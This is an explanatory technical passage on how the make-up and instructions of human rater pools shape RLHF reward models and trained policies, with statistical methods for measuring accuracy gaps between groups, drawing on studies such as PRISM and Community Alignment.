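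Two disclosures from 2025 give comparable detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons. The median rater made 67 of them, and 2,215 of the raters form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. (The paper lists 115 raters for Anthropic's dataset, but that figure counts only the general workers in the survey.) OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people ranked answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and postponed or rejected others. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but did not exercise authority. OpenAI's survey also doesn't describe the raters whose comparisons train its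 models.

| Data | Raters | Countries and languages | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Mostly US and Southeast Asia; over 96% English | Put helpfulness first |
| Anthropic (2022) | At least 143; about 20 supplied 80% | Mostly US; all English | Choose the more helpful and honest answer, or the more harmful one |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries; 99% English | None on what makes an answer good |
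| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; 66% not English | Choose the preferred answer |
| OpenAI survey (2025) | About 1,000 | Living in 19 countries, a third in the US; all read English | Rank by own preference |

The published survey questions for InstructGPT, Anthropic's data and PRISM do not cover politics, which makes them less useful for studying contested questions.

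Broad descriptions of raters cannot replace these figures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that OpenAI's feedback became much more diverse once users in 193 countries could give it, but a list of countries shows only who can respond. The people who do respond select themselves, as voters on the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards mention raters briefly and too vaguely to compare them with a population.

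### How many people the data represent

Suppose a group makes up 2% of the target population. The chance that a random pool of 40 raters includes none of its members is $0.98^{40} = 0.446$, or about 45%. The chance that it includes exactly one, whose personal tastes then stand in for the whole group, is another 36%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, the developer needs 149 raters. Real pools are not random draws, so people who rarely do crowdwork or don't read English are even less likely to be included.

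The number of raters is also misleading when a few of them do most of the work. Let $w_i$ be the share of the comparisons that rater $i$ supplied. If raters' preferences vary independently with variance $s^2$, the average preference in the data has variance $s^2\sum_i w_i^2$. For $n$ raters who contribute equally, the variance is $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

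$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 raters supply 80% of the data, and raters within each group contribute equally. Each of the 20 supplies 4%, and each of the other 80 supplies 0.25%. The sum of the squared shares is $20 \times 0.04^2 + 80 \times 0.0025^2 = 0.0325$. Its reciprocal is about 31, so the pool counts as about 31 equal raters.

Recruiting more occasional raters would hardly change this. Even if an unlimited number of people shared the remaining 20%, the sum of squared shares would be at least 0.032 and the effective number of raters at most 31.25. Anthropic's early data had roughly this split, so it was equivalent to ratings from at most about 31 people contributing equally.

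Collecting more comparisons from the same raters does little to make up for missing raters. Suppose people choose the shorter of two answers 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. If $n$ randomly chosen raters each make $m$ comparisons, the variance of their average rate of choosing the shorter answer is $0.04/n + 0.21/(nm)$. The first term comes from differences between people, and the second from chance in their individual choices. Increasing $m$ shrinks only the second term.

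| Raters | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

An estimate from 1,000 people who each answer once has half the error of an estimate from 40 people who give 100,000 answers in total. If the pool leaves out a group, extra comparisons only reduce the model's uncertainty around the wrong average.

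Large datasets can easily hide this problem. About 40 OpenAI contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. This volume was still useful, because a reward model needs training data on many topics and kinds of answer. But only one contractor judged most of the comparisons, so the data are little help in finding the prompts on which contractors disagreed.

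### What changed when different people did the rating

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate panels choosing one model for everyone. Each panel picked whichever of 21 models its members had rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how other people had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. In the US data, panels of 100 men picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative panels of the same size.

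The choices of panels of 100 white participants seemed to suit the US population as a whole slightly better than those of representative panels, but they suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the white panels were better.

No panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US data was people's top choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. Picking at random would give 25%.

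The rankings also changed by region. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since which of the top ten models came first varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. The rankings could also differ because participants in different regions asked about different things, since one model did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly in unguided ones.

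PRISM is good evidence that the choice of raters can change which finished model ranks highest. The researchers did not train reward models on the different panels in these experiments, so the size of the effect on a reward model is still unknown.

### Instructions can override who the raters are

While collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one answer helps while the other refuses. A contractor who follows the instructions should choose the helpful answer for the training data and the refusal for the evaluation, even if their own opinion hasn't changed.

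The wording of the raters' instructions can affect the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. But raters don't always follow instructions. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

If the instructions are strict, replacing the raters may change very little. A developer can measure this by giving comparable raters the same pairs of responses under two sets of instructions. If choices differ more between the two sets than between demographic groups under one set, rewriting the instructions will matter more than recruiting new raters. Because PRISM has no guidelines, it is well suited to studying people's own preferences, but it may overstate how much demographics matter in data collected under detailed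 rules.

### Do demographics predict preferences?

The main objection to this check is that age, gender and ethnicity predict little about which answer a particular person will prefer. If so, a developer could match its raters to the census perfectly and learn almost nothing from the comparison.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, provide the best evidence for the objection. They trained language models, with the same kind of architecture as a reward model, to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. When a rater's other ratings were in the training data, adding the rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, and adding an ID number improved them much more. For raters who were not in the training data, the demographic details gave almost no improvement over the text alone.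 The earlier gain came mainly from raters with a unique combination of attributes, which identified them as an ID number would.

The study is a limited guide to reward models because its raters scored single texts instead of choosing between answers, and the attributes did not include politics or country. One of the five datasets had only 104 raters, which may be too few for a model to learn how groups differ.

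Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found larger differences. They asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk to pairs of models from a set of 28 and choose between them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

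All three researchers work at Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters. Participants also chose their own topics, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so their ranks can jump easily. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity.

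Other recent results suggest that the importance of who the raters are depends on the subject and the category. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested how well a language model could predict whether people agreed with various propositions. Without any information about the person, the model scored about 50 on religion, politics and miscellaneous topics. Adding demographic details raised the score to 63.1 on religion and 57.5 on politics, but only to 50.5 on miscellaneous topics. A developer should therefore expect the make-up of the rater pool to matter more for questions about prayer than for questions about recipes.

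*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined how annotators' backgrounds affect whether they label tweets as sexist. The content of the tweet mattered more than the annotator's background, and neither gender nor age had a significant effect. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would apply the label were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. If white annotators labelled a tweet sexist half the time, Black annotators would do so about 85% of the time. Annotators from Africa were far less likely than others to apply the label, so "Black" may be too broad a category to predict much on its own.

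*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant effect of location, language or experience on whether 57 people preferred original AI answers or versions edited to reduce harm. But it estimated that speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the edited version. With so few participants, a real difference of that size can fail a significance test, so small studies cannot settle whether these characteristics affect preferences.

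Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we separate predicting individual preferences from comparing group averages. A characteristic can be a weak predictor of any one person's preference and still reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people prefer answer A to answer B, and the two groups are equally large. Knowing someone's age raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to only 60%. But a reward model fitted to older raters scores A 0.405 higher than B, while one fitted to younger raters scores B higher by the same amount.

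Matching raters to users by demographics has limits. In the same example, balancing the pool by age corrects the average, but 40% of each group still disagrees with its own majority. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found wide variation within countries. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, and in every country substantial numbers preferred secular answers while others preferred traditional ones. Some of that variation is noise, because each person's score was based on a handful of choices, but it would still be rash to treat one Brazilian rater as representative of Brazil.

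A rater pool that matches the population on age, ethnicity and gender has not left out or badly underrepresented any of those groups. The raters may still differ from the population in politics or religion, and people who sign up for paid rating work may not think like others of their age. A pool can also match on age and ethnicity separately but contain no older Black raters.

A representative pool of raters also cannot reveal a preference if the candidate answers don't differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious rater who would like a reply that draws on faith cannot record this if all the candidate answers are secular. When the researchers sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models, the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers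 with diverse values raised this to 60%. A developer whose candidate answers are all alike should diversify them before paying for a more representative pool.

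## Measuring how well the reward model predicts each group

Even a well-matched rater pool can produce a reward model that predicts some groups' choices much better than others'. To check for this, a developer can set aside some of each group's choices before training and then measure group accuracy, which is the share of those choices where the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

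The developer should set aside all of a rater's choices for testing, not just a few, or the model may do well only because it learned that person's habits from the rest. Raj (2026) split the PRISM data this way in *PEBS*, training a reward model on 1,113 participants and testing it on another 278. It predicted 64% of their choices. A model could reach that overall figure by predicting 64% of everyone's choices, or 70% for four fifths of people and 40% for the rest.

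*P-GenRM* (2026), which presents a personalised reward model, reports an accuracy on PRISM of 65.32% over all choices and 65.21% when averaged across clusters of similar users, weighting each cluster equally. The close match is reassuring, but an average can still hide a group that the model predicts badly, so it is better to publish every group's figure. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) formally define a model as fair if its performance on any two groups differs by no more than a chosen tolerance. A model that predicts everyone's choices equally badly would meet this definition, so the accuracies matter as well as the gap.

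### What happens when one group outnumbers another

Chakraborty and colleagues ran the clearest demonstration, in which GPT-4 chose between answers on behalf of two groups of imaginary users, with 40 users in each. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers split each group into 30 users available for training and 10 for testing. They varied the ratio of the first group to the second in the training data and fitted a single reward model to each mixture, starting from Tulu2-7B, an open language model.

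| Ratio in training data | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the model predicted only 42% of the minority's choices correctly. Reversing all its rankings would have raised that to 58%. The model predicted 70.4% of the minority's choices correctly when the groups were equal in size, so they were not inherently hard to predict.

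Chakraborty and colleagues report the plain average of the two groups' accuracies as the total accuracy, and it falls as the group sizes become more unequal. But a developer who tests on a random sample of choices would get the weighted average in the last column. At a ratio of ten to one, this is $(10 \times 71.6 + 42.0)/11 = 68.9\%$, slightly higher than when the groups were equal in size, so the developer would not see from it that accuracy for the smaller group is only 42.0%.

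Most of the decline in how well the reward model predicted the minority's choices came as the ratio of majority to minority rose from 1:1 to 2:1. The averaging result predicts this pattern for groups that consistently make opposite choices, because once one group outnumbers the other, further imbalance doesn't change the ranking.

Averaging does not explain everything in the table, though. When two groups disagree about a pair, any ranking matches only one group's choice. If both groups had judged the same test pairs, the majority should have gained a point on disputed pairs for every point the minority lost on them. But between 1:1 and 10:1, the majority gained only 4.8 points while the minority lost 28.4. Either the groups had different test pairs or the model also got worse at predicting choices they agreed on. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by giving both groups the same test pairs.

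The simulation also deliberately made the two groups very different. All 40 users in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, and the two instructions were close to opposites. The experiment therefore shows that a single reward model can fail a minority without lowering overall accuracy, but not how large the gap would be between, say, older and younger people.

The researchers also checked what the trained policies wrote. In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred more positive reviews and the other 20% preferred shorter ones. With a single reward model, the policy wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, and a policy trained with a separate reward for each group wrote them.

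For the larger model, GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging them by each group's preferences. The table shows how often the trained policy won. It includes two more pairs of simulated groups.

| Majority and minority preferences | Minority's win rate at 1:1 | Minority's win rate at 10:1 | Majority's win rate at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
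| School level; PhD level | 52.0% | 45.1% | 55.1% |
| Concise; informative | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Friendly; unfriendly | 52.6% | 45.0% | 56.0% |

A win rate below 50% means that GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's answers to be worse for the minority than the original model's. With 50 prompts, the standard error of each rate is about 7 points, so none of the three drops is convincing alone. But since all three are in the same direction, together they are modest evidence that the failure affects the policy. GPT-4 was both rater and judge, so the experiment does not show that people would notice the difference.

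### How many choices the test needs

The gap between two groups' accuracies has this standard error if every choice is independent:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test choices. For accuracies of 71.6% and 42% and 200 choices per group, the gap is 29.6 points with a standard error of 4.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 39 points.

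In practice, several choices come from the same person, and a model that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the others. If each rater makes $m$ choices and the model's successes on them have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose each group's 200 choices come from ten raters making 20 choices each, and the correlation is 0.1. The factor is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, which raises the standard error to about 8 points. A gap of 30 points would still be clear, but a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance.

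As with training data, adding raters helps far more than collecting more choices from the same people. If the same ten people make 200 choices each, the standard error is still 6.8 points. Spreading the same 2,000 choices per group over 100 raters would reduce it to 2.5 points.

A developer who does not know the correlation can use a bootstrap, which draws raters at random with replacement, keeps all the choices of each rater drawn, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the recalculated gaps estimates the standard error. Raj used 4,000 such repetitions to test a different measure on PRISM. The method is unreliable with only about ten raters per group.

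The smallest group limits the precision of the whole test. If the reward model correctly predicts 42% of only 50 independent minority choices, the standard error of the accuracy gap is at least 7 points, however many choices the majority supplies. Choi and colleagues prove a similar limit for training a reward model to treat groups equally, where part of the possible error shrinks only as the smallest group grows.

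Developers should also choose the groups before they see the results. Twelve groups make 66 pairs, and even if the model predicted every group equally well, about three of those pairs would show a significant gap at the usual 5% threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to the simulated results. Chakraborty and colleagues' group accuracies are all multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests 250 test choices per group. If so, the gap between groups at 10:1 is much too large to be due to chance, but the minority's drop from 45.2% to 42.0% between 6:1 and 10:1 is well within the margin of error.

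### Why equal accuracy may not mean equal treatment

Some choices are unpredictable because members of the same group disagree. If 70% of a group prefers answer A to answer B, no reward model can correctly predict more than 70% of the group's choices on that pair. The highest accuracy it can reach over many pairs is the average share of the group that prefers the more popular answer.

Because of this ceiling, a reward model can have higher raw accuracy for one group while siding more often with another group's majority. Suppose older raters split 90–10 on every pair, younger raters split 70–30, and the model predicts 75% of the older raters' choices and 65% of the younger raters'. If the model sides with the older majority on a share $m$ of the pairs, its accuracy for that group is $0.9m + 0.1(1-m)$. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives $m \approx 0.81$. The same calculation for younger raters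 gives 0.88, so the model sides with the younger majority more often.

To estimate the ceiling, a developer needs several people from each group to judge the same pairs. The developer can then predict each person's choice from the majority of the others in their group and measure how often the prediction is right. With only a few people per pair, this estimate is slightly low, because the majority in a small sample sometimes differs from the majority in the whole group.

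Errors in the labels also limit accuracy. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that an open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public dataset contradicted the human choice in 26% of that dataset's pairs, even though it was trained on them. On pairs that the model got wrong both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that the model got right both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or noisy labels cause some of the errors. That is plausible, but two language models can share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that the rater made a mistake.

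Training a second reward model on only one group's choices can help show whether other groups' choices outweigh that group's in the pooled model. If the second model predicts the group's held-out choices better than the pooled model does, despite having less training data, pooling is hurting predictions for that group. If it does no better, the group's choices may be hard to predict, or there may be too few of them to train a good model.

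Two groups that make the same choice on 90% of test pairs can differ in accuracy by at most 10 points, even if the model matches the majority's choice on every disputed pair. Developers should therefore report accuracy on disputed pairs separately. They should use one set of raters to find those pairs and another to test the model on them, because some disagreements in any sample arise by chance.

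Overall accuracy can hide large differences between posts on which annotators agree and posts on which they disagree. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a hate-speech classifier trained on majority labels classified 69% of all posts correctly. Its accuracy was roughly 80% when annotators agreed, but only 58% when they disagreed. Some of that difference is unavoidable because of the ceiling on accuracy.

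Comparing groups' average judgments can miss disagreement as well. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports that in a dataset on irony, men labelled 32.3% of items as ironic and women 30.4%, yet the men's majority label differed from the women's on 26% of items. If only a few people of each gender judged an item, chance would account for some of those differences. But a model trained on the overall majority's labels also predicted women's judgments less well than men's. Its Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, was 0.318 for women and 0.283 for men.

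Scores of this kind usefully supplement group accuracy, which counts a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. The two measures can give different results. Raj adjusted a reward model's scores to fit how each PRISM participant used the rating scale, since some people rate everything generously and others hardly use the top of the scale. The adjustment improved the predicted probabilities but left accuracy unchanged, because stretching or shifting all of a person's scores does not change their order.

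Raj also checked whether six personal characteristics, including age, education and politics, explained how participants used the scale. Only gender had a clear effect, accounting for 1.8% of the variation in one of the two adjustments. This finding concerns rating habits rather than which answers people prefer, but it is another reason not to rely on demographic groups alone. Developers can also group raters by their past choices, provided they form the groups before looking at the test data.

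*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences in average scores between groups in every reward model tested. These averages cannot show whether a model predicts a group's choices. Rankings depend only on the differences between responses' scores, so a group's average could rise without changing any ranking.

### Comparing reward models with opinion surveys

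Outside researchers rarely have held-out choices from a model's own raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) instead compared seven open reward models with people's opinions, using PRISM and OpinionQA. The OpinionQA part used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and covered 60 groups of Americans.

For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer and converted each score $r$ into a share proportional to $e^r$, then measured how far these shares were from those in a group's real answers. Suppose a question has three ordered options, and the model's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, while the group's are 20%, 30% and 50%. Turning one set into the other means moving 30% of the answers by two steps, a distance of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. The largest possible distance is 2, so the match is $1 - 0.6/2 = 0.7$. A group's final figure is its average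 match over all questions.

The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. But the models tended to match the same groups better than others. When Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

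| Trait | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Citizenship has only two groups, so any two models either agree completely or disagree completely about their order. The average of 0.05 means that five of the seven models ranked citizens and non-citizens one way and two ranked them the other way.

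The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, so they did not simply favour privileged groups. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly.

The method may have produced part of this pattern. If a reward model's scores are close together, the calculation gives every option a similar share, which resembles the answers of a divided group more than those of a group with firm opinions. Doubling all the scores makes the shares more uneven without changing any ranking, and a developer could cancel the effect on the policy by doubling the penalty strength $\beta$. The 0.67 correlation is therefore better evidence that the models share a pattern than that they would teach a policy to favour these groups.

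The study has other limits. Its main results use one way of formatting the questions, although Elle varied the format of one question and found that the rankings held up. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, from models that are now old. We also can't infer from a person's answer to a survey question about robots taking their job which chatbot answer on the subject they would prefer.

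The bias may come from the base model as well as from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data with identical settings. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. Training on 77,000 comparisons narrowed this difference but did not remove it. With about 100,000 comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma was much smaller, but models based on Qwen still differed from both.

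Single words are a narrow test, but the result means that a mismatch with a group's opinions does not by itself show that the rater pool is the cause. A developer can check this by training reward models from two different base models on the same comparisons. If accuracy for a group changes substantially, the base model is responsible for some of the gap.

### When the data don't identify the raters

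Many datasets do not record who made each choice, so nobody can calculate group accuracy from them. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed, looks for signs of hidden disagreement in the choices themselves. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, it outputs an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each answer, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

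$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role here as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. Developers choose the averages and spreads that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

A single pair of answers is not enough to estimate the spread. If A wins 80% of the time, a small lead with little spread fits the result as well as a large lead with a lot of spread. Estimating the spread requires comparisons with other answers. Suppose an answer has an average score of 1 and is compared with a poor answer at −2 and a good one at 3, both with spreads of 0.5. If its own spread is also 0.5, it will beat the poor answer almost every time and the good one almost never. If its spread is 3, because some people love it and others dislike it, it will beat the poor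 answer 84% of the time and the good one 26% of the time. A model trained on many such comparisons can learn that the answer has a large spread.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation that the answers themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu}{\text{variance of } \mu + \text{average of } s^2}$$

If the variance of the averages is 4 and the mean squared spread is 1, $r^2$ is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the estimated share due to hidden context. More data of the same kind will not remove this share, because it measures disagreement in the choices rather than uncertainty from a small sample.

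The researchers first tested the method on an artificial problem in which each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued answers below 0.8 the same way. Above 0.8, an answer had twice its usual value in half of the judgments and no value in the other half. The method correctly assigned wide spreads to the answers above 0.8.

They then used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without telling the model which of the two standards applied to each comparison. They also tried a version of the method that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores instead of using an average and a spread.

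| Training data | $r^2$, average and spread | $r^2$, fixed set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest figure for the mixed data, so the method detected a conflict with no prior information about it. The first version also predicted helpfulness choices as well as an ordinary reward model trained on the same mixed data (68.4% against 68.2%).

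The table also shows that no single value of $r^2$ counts as a pass, because 0.53 indicates mixed standards in one column and a single standard in the other. A developer needs to compare $r^2$ with a baseline, such as the same version fitted to an equal amount of data from raters who share instructions and tend to agree.

Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every average score for one prompt doesn't affect the predicted choices. When the data cover many prompts, though, it does change the variance of $\mu$ across the dataset, and therefore $r^2$. Calculating the variance within each prompt and then averaging over prompts would avoid this problem.

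The cause of a wide spread is also unclear, since it can come from two groups with opposite tastes, careless raters, or instructions that people interpret differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with the widest spreads. A developer can also show those answers to new raters whose groups it knows, then use their choices as held-out data to calculate group accuracy on the pairs most likely to divide people.

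## Checking whether the gap reaches the trained model's answers

Group accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing answers, but users see only the answers the policy writes. A gap in the reward model may affect those answers very little, or much more than the accuracy figures suggest.

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores page-long answers above short ones for younger users. If the starting model nearly always writes short answers and training changes it only a little, younger users will rarely see a long answer, and those who do can ask for a shorter one. But training may also make the policy stop writing the minority's favourite answer, even if the reward model scores it only slightly below the majority's. A developer therefore has to test the trained model's answers, then find out whether the raters caused any slant.

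### Changing only the raters

The most direct test is to train two policies that differ only in whose choices they learned from. Two groups of equal size, say older and younger people, judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. The developer fits a reward model to each group's choices, starting from the same base model, then trains a policy against each reward model with identical settings. New members of both groups then compare the two policies' answers to new prompts without knowing which policy produced which answer.

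Judges from both groups are necessary because the same result in one group can have different explanations:

| Older judges who prefer the policy trained on older raters | Younger judges who prefer that policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 42% | The groups want different answers, and the choice of raters affects who gets them |
| 58% | 58% | The older raters produced better training data for everyone, perhaps by taking more care |
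| 50% | 50% | Changing the raters made no difference that the judges noticed |

If a group's true preference is 55 to 45, the test needs about 800 independent judgments from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Two training runs can also differ by chance. To measure how much, the developer can split one group's raters at random, train a policy on each half, and have the same judges compare the two policies.

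Groups may also differ in how much their members agree. Suppose older raters prefer answer A to answer B by 90 to 10, and younger raters prefer it by 70 to 30. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the policy trained on older raters' preferences would give A 99% of the time, and the policy trained on younger raters' preferences would give it 84% of the time. The policies differ even though both groups have the same favourite, so the developer should also check whether the two reward models rank the answers differently.

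This experiment tests the sampling claim. To test the aggregation claim, the developer can train a third policy on an equal mix of both groups' choices and ask each group to compare it with the policy trained only on that group's choices.

### An experiment with real groups of raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design with real raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Each person scored five answers on a scale from one to five for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see some offensive ones.

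The researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven open models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher with liberal raters |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher with white raters |
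| Women and men | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower with female raters |

Emotional awareness was a yes-or-no score, so 5 points means about one more answer in 20 was scored as emotionally aware. Toxicity was scored from 0 to 1, so 3.4 points is 0.034 on that scale.

The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Compared with the original models, toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they kept every rating and by 15.8 when they kept only the majority's rating of each answer, a difference of 8.4 points. Part of this difference could be due to the amount of data, because each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels. But averaging the ratings leaves one label per answer, just as taking the majority's rating does, and it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points. A rater who finds an answer much more toxic than the others do changes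 the average but may not change the majority label.

Picking one rater at random reduced toxicity by 14.6 points, and the majority rule did little better. With three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Using only the answers all raters agreed on worked worst, at 3.9 points, but this rule discarded most of the data because raters disagreed on about 85% of answers. These results are good evidence that a majority vote wastes information, but they don't show that people in the minority liked the resulting model better.

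Members of the same group often disagreed too. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns an average that many women would disagree with.

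No members of the groups judged the finished models, so the most important question, whether they would notice the gap, remains open. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but Black and conservative participants tended to rate answers as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants did. A model that GPT-4o-mini scores 4.7 points lower may therefore seem no less emotionally aware to Black users.

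The groups also did not judge the same set of answers. Each participant received five at random from 1,761, so the 138 Black participants could have rated at most 690 of them. The differences were consistent across the seven models, but all seven were trained on the same ratings, so this consistency doesn't rule out chance in who rated which answers. The study also covered only gender-related prompts, where men and women are more likely to disagree about toxicity than on a topic such as spreadsheet formulas. Since DPO uses no separate reward model, the results can't link a gap between groups in reward model accuracy to a difference in the trained model's answers.

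### Raters can choose only from the answers they see

Changing the raters may have no effect if the groups have nothing to disagree about in the candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in Community Alignment by measuring how much people's preferences and models' answers vary on the same scales.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four answers to each. Three answers were hand-picked, one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's usual answer. Most prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.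 Choosing the answer at the traditional or survival end scored 0, the balanced answer 0.5 and the answer at the other end 1. A person's score was the average across their choices.

The 21 models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closer to one end of the scale than the balanced answer was. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The slant was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

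The comparison probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models. Chance affects people's scores more, because each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices, if the prompts were evenly divided between the two scales, while a model's is based on about 21 answers. People also chose from options that included a traditional answer, and someone who picks a religious reply when offered one may also be happy with a secular one. But neither point explains why nearly all the models' scores were on the same side.

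This slant also affects what a reward model learns. A religious rater who sees only secular condolences can still pick the warmest or the shortest, so the reward model learns about warmth or length instead of faith. Making the language model's word choices more random would not solve this, since Zhang and colleagues found that it did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

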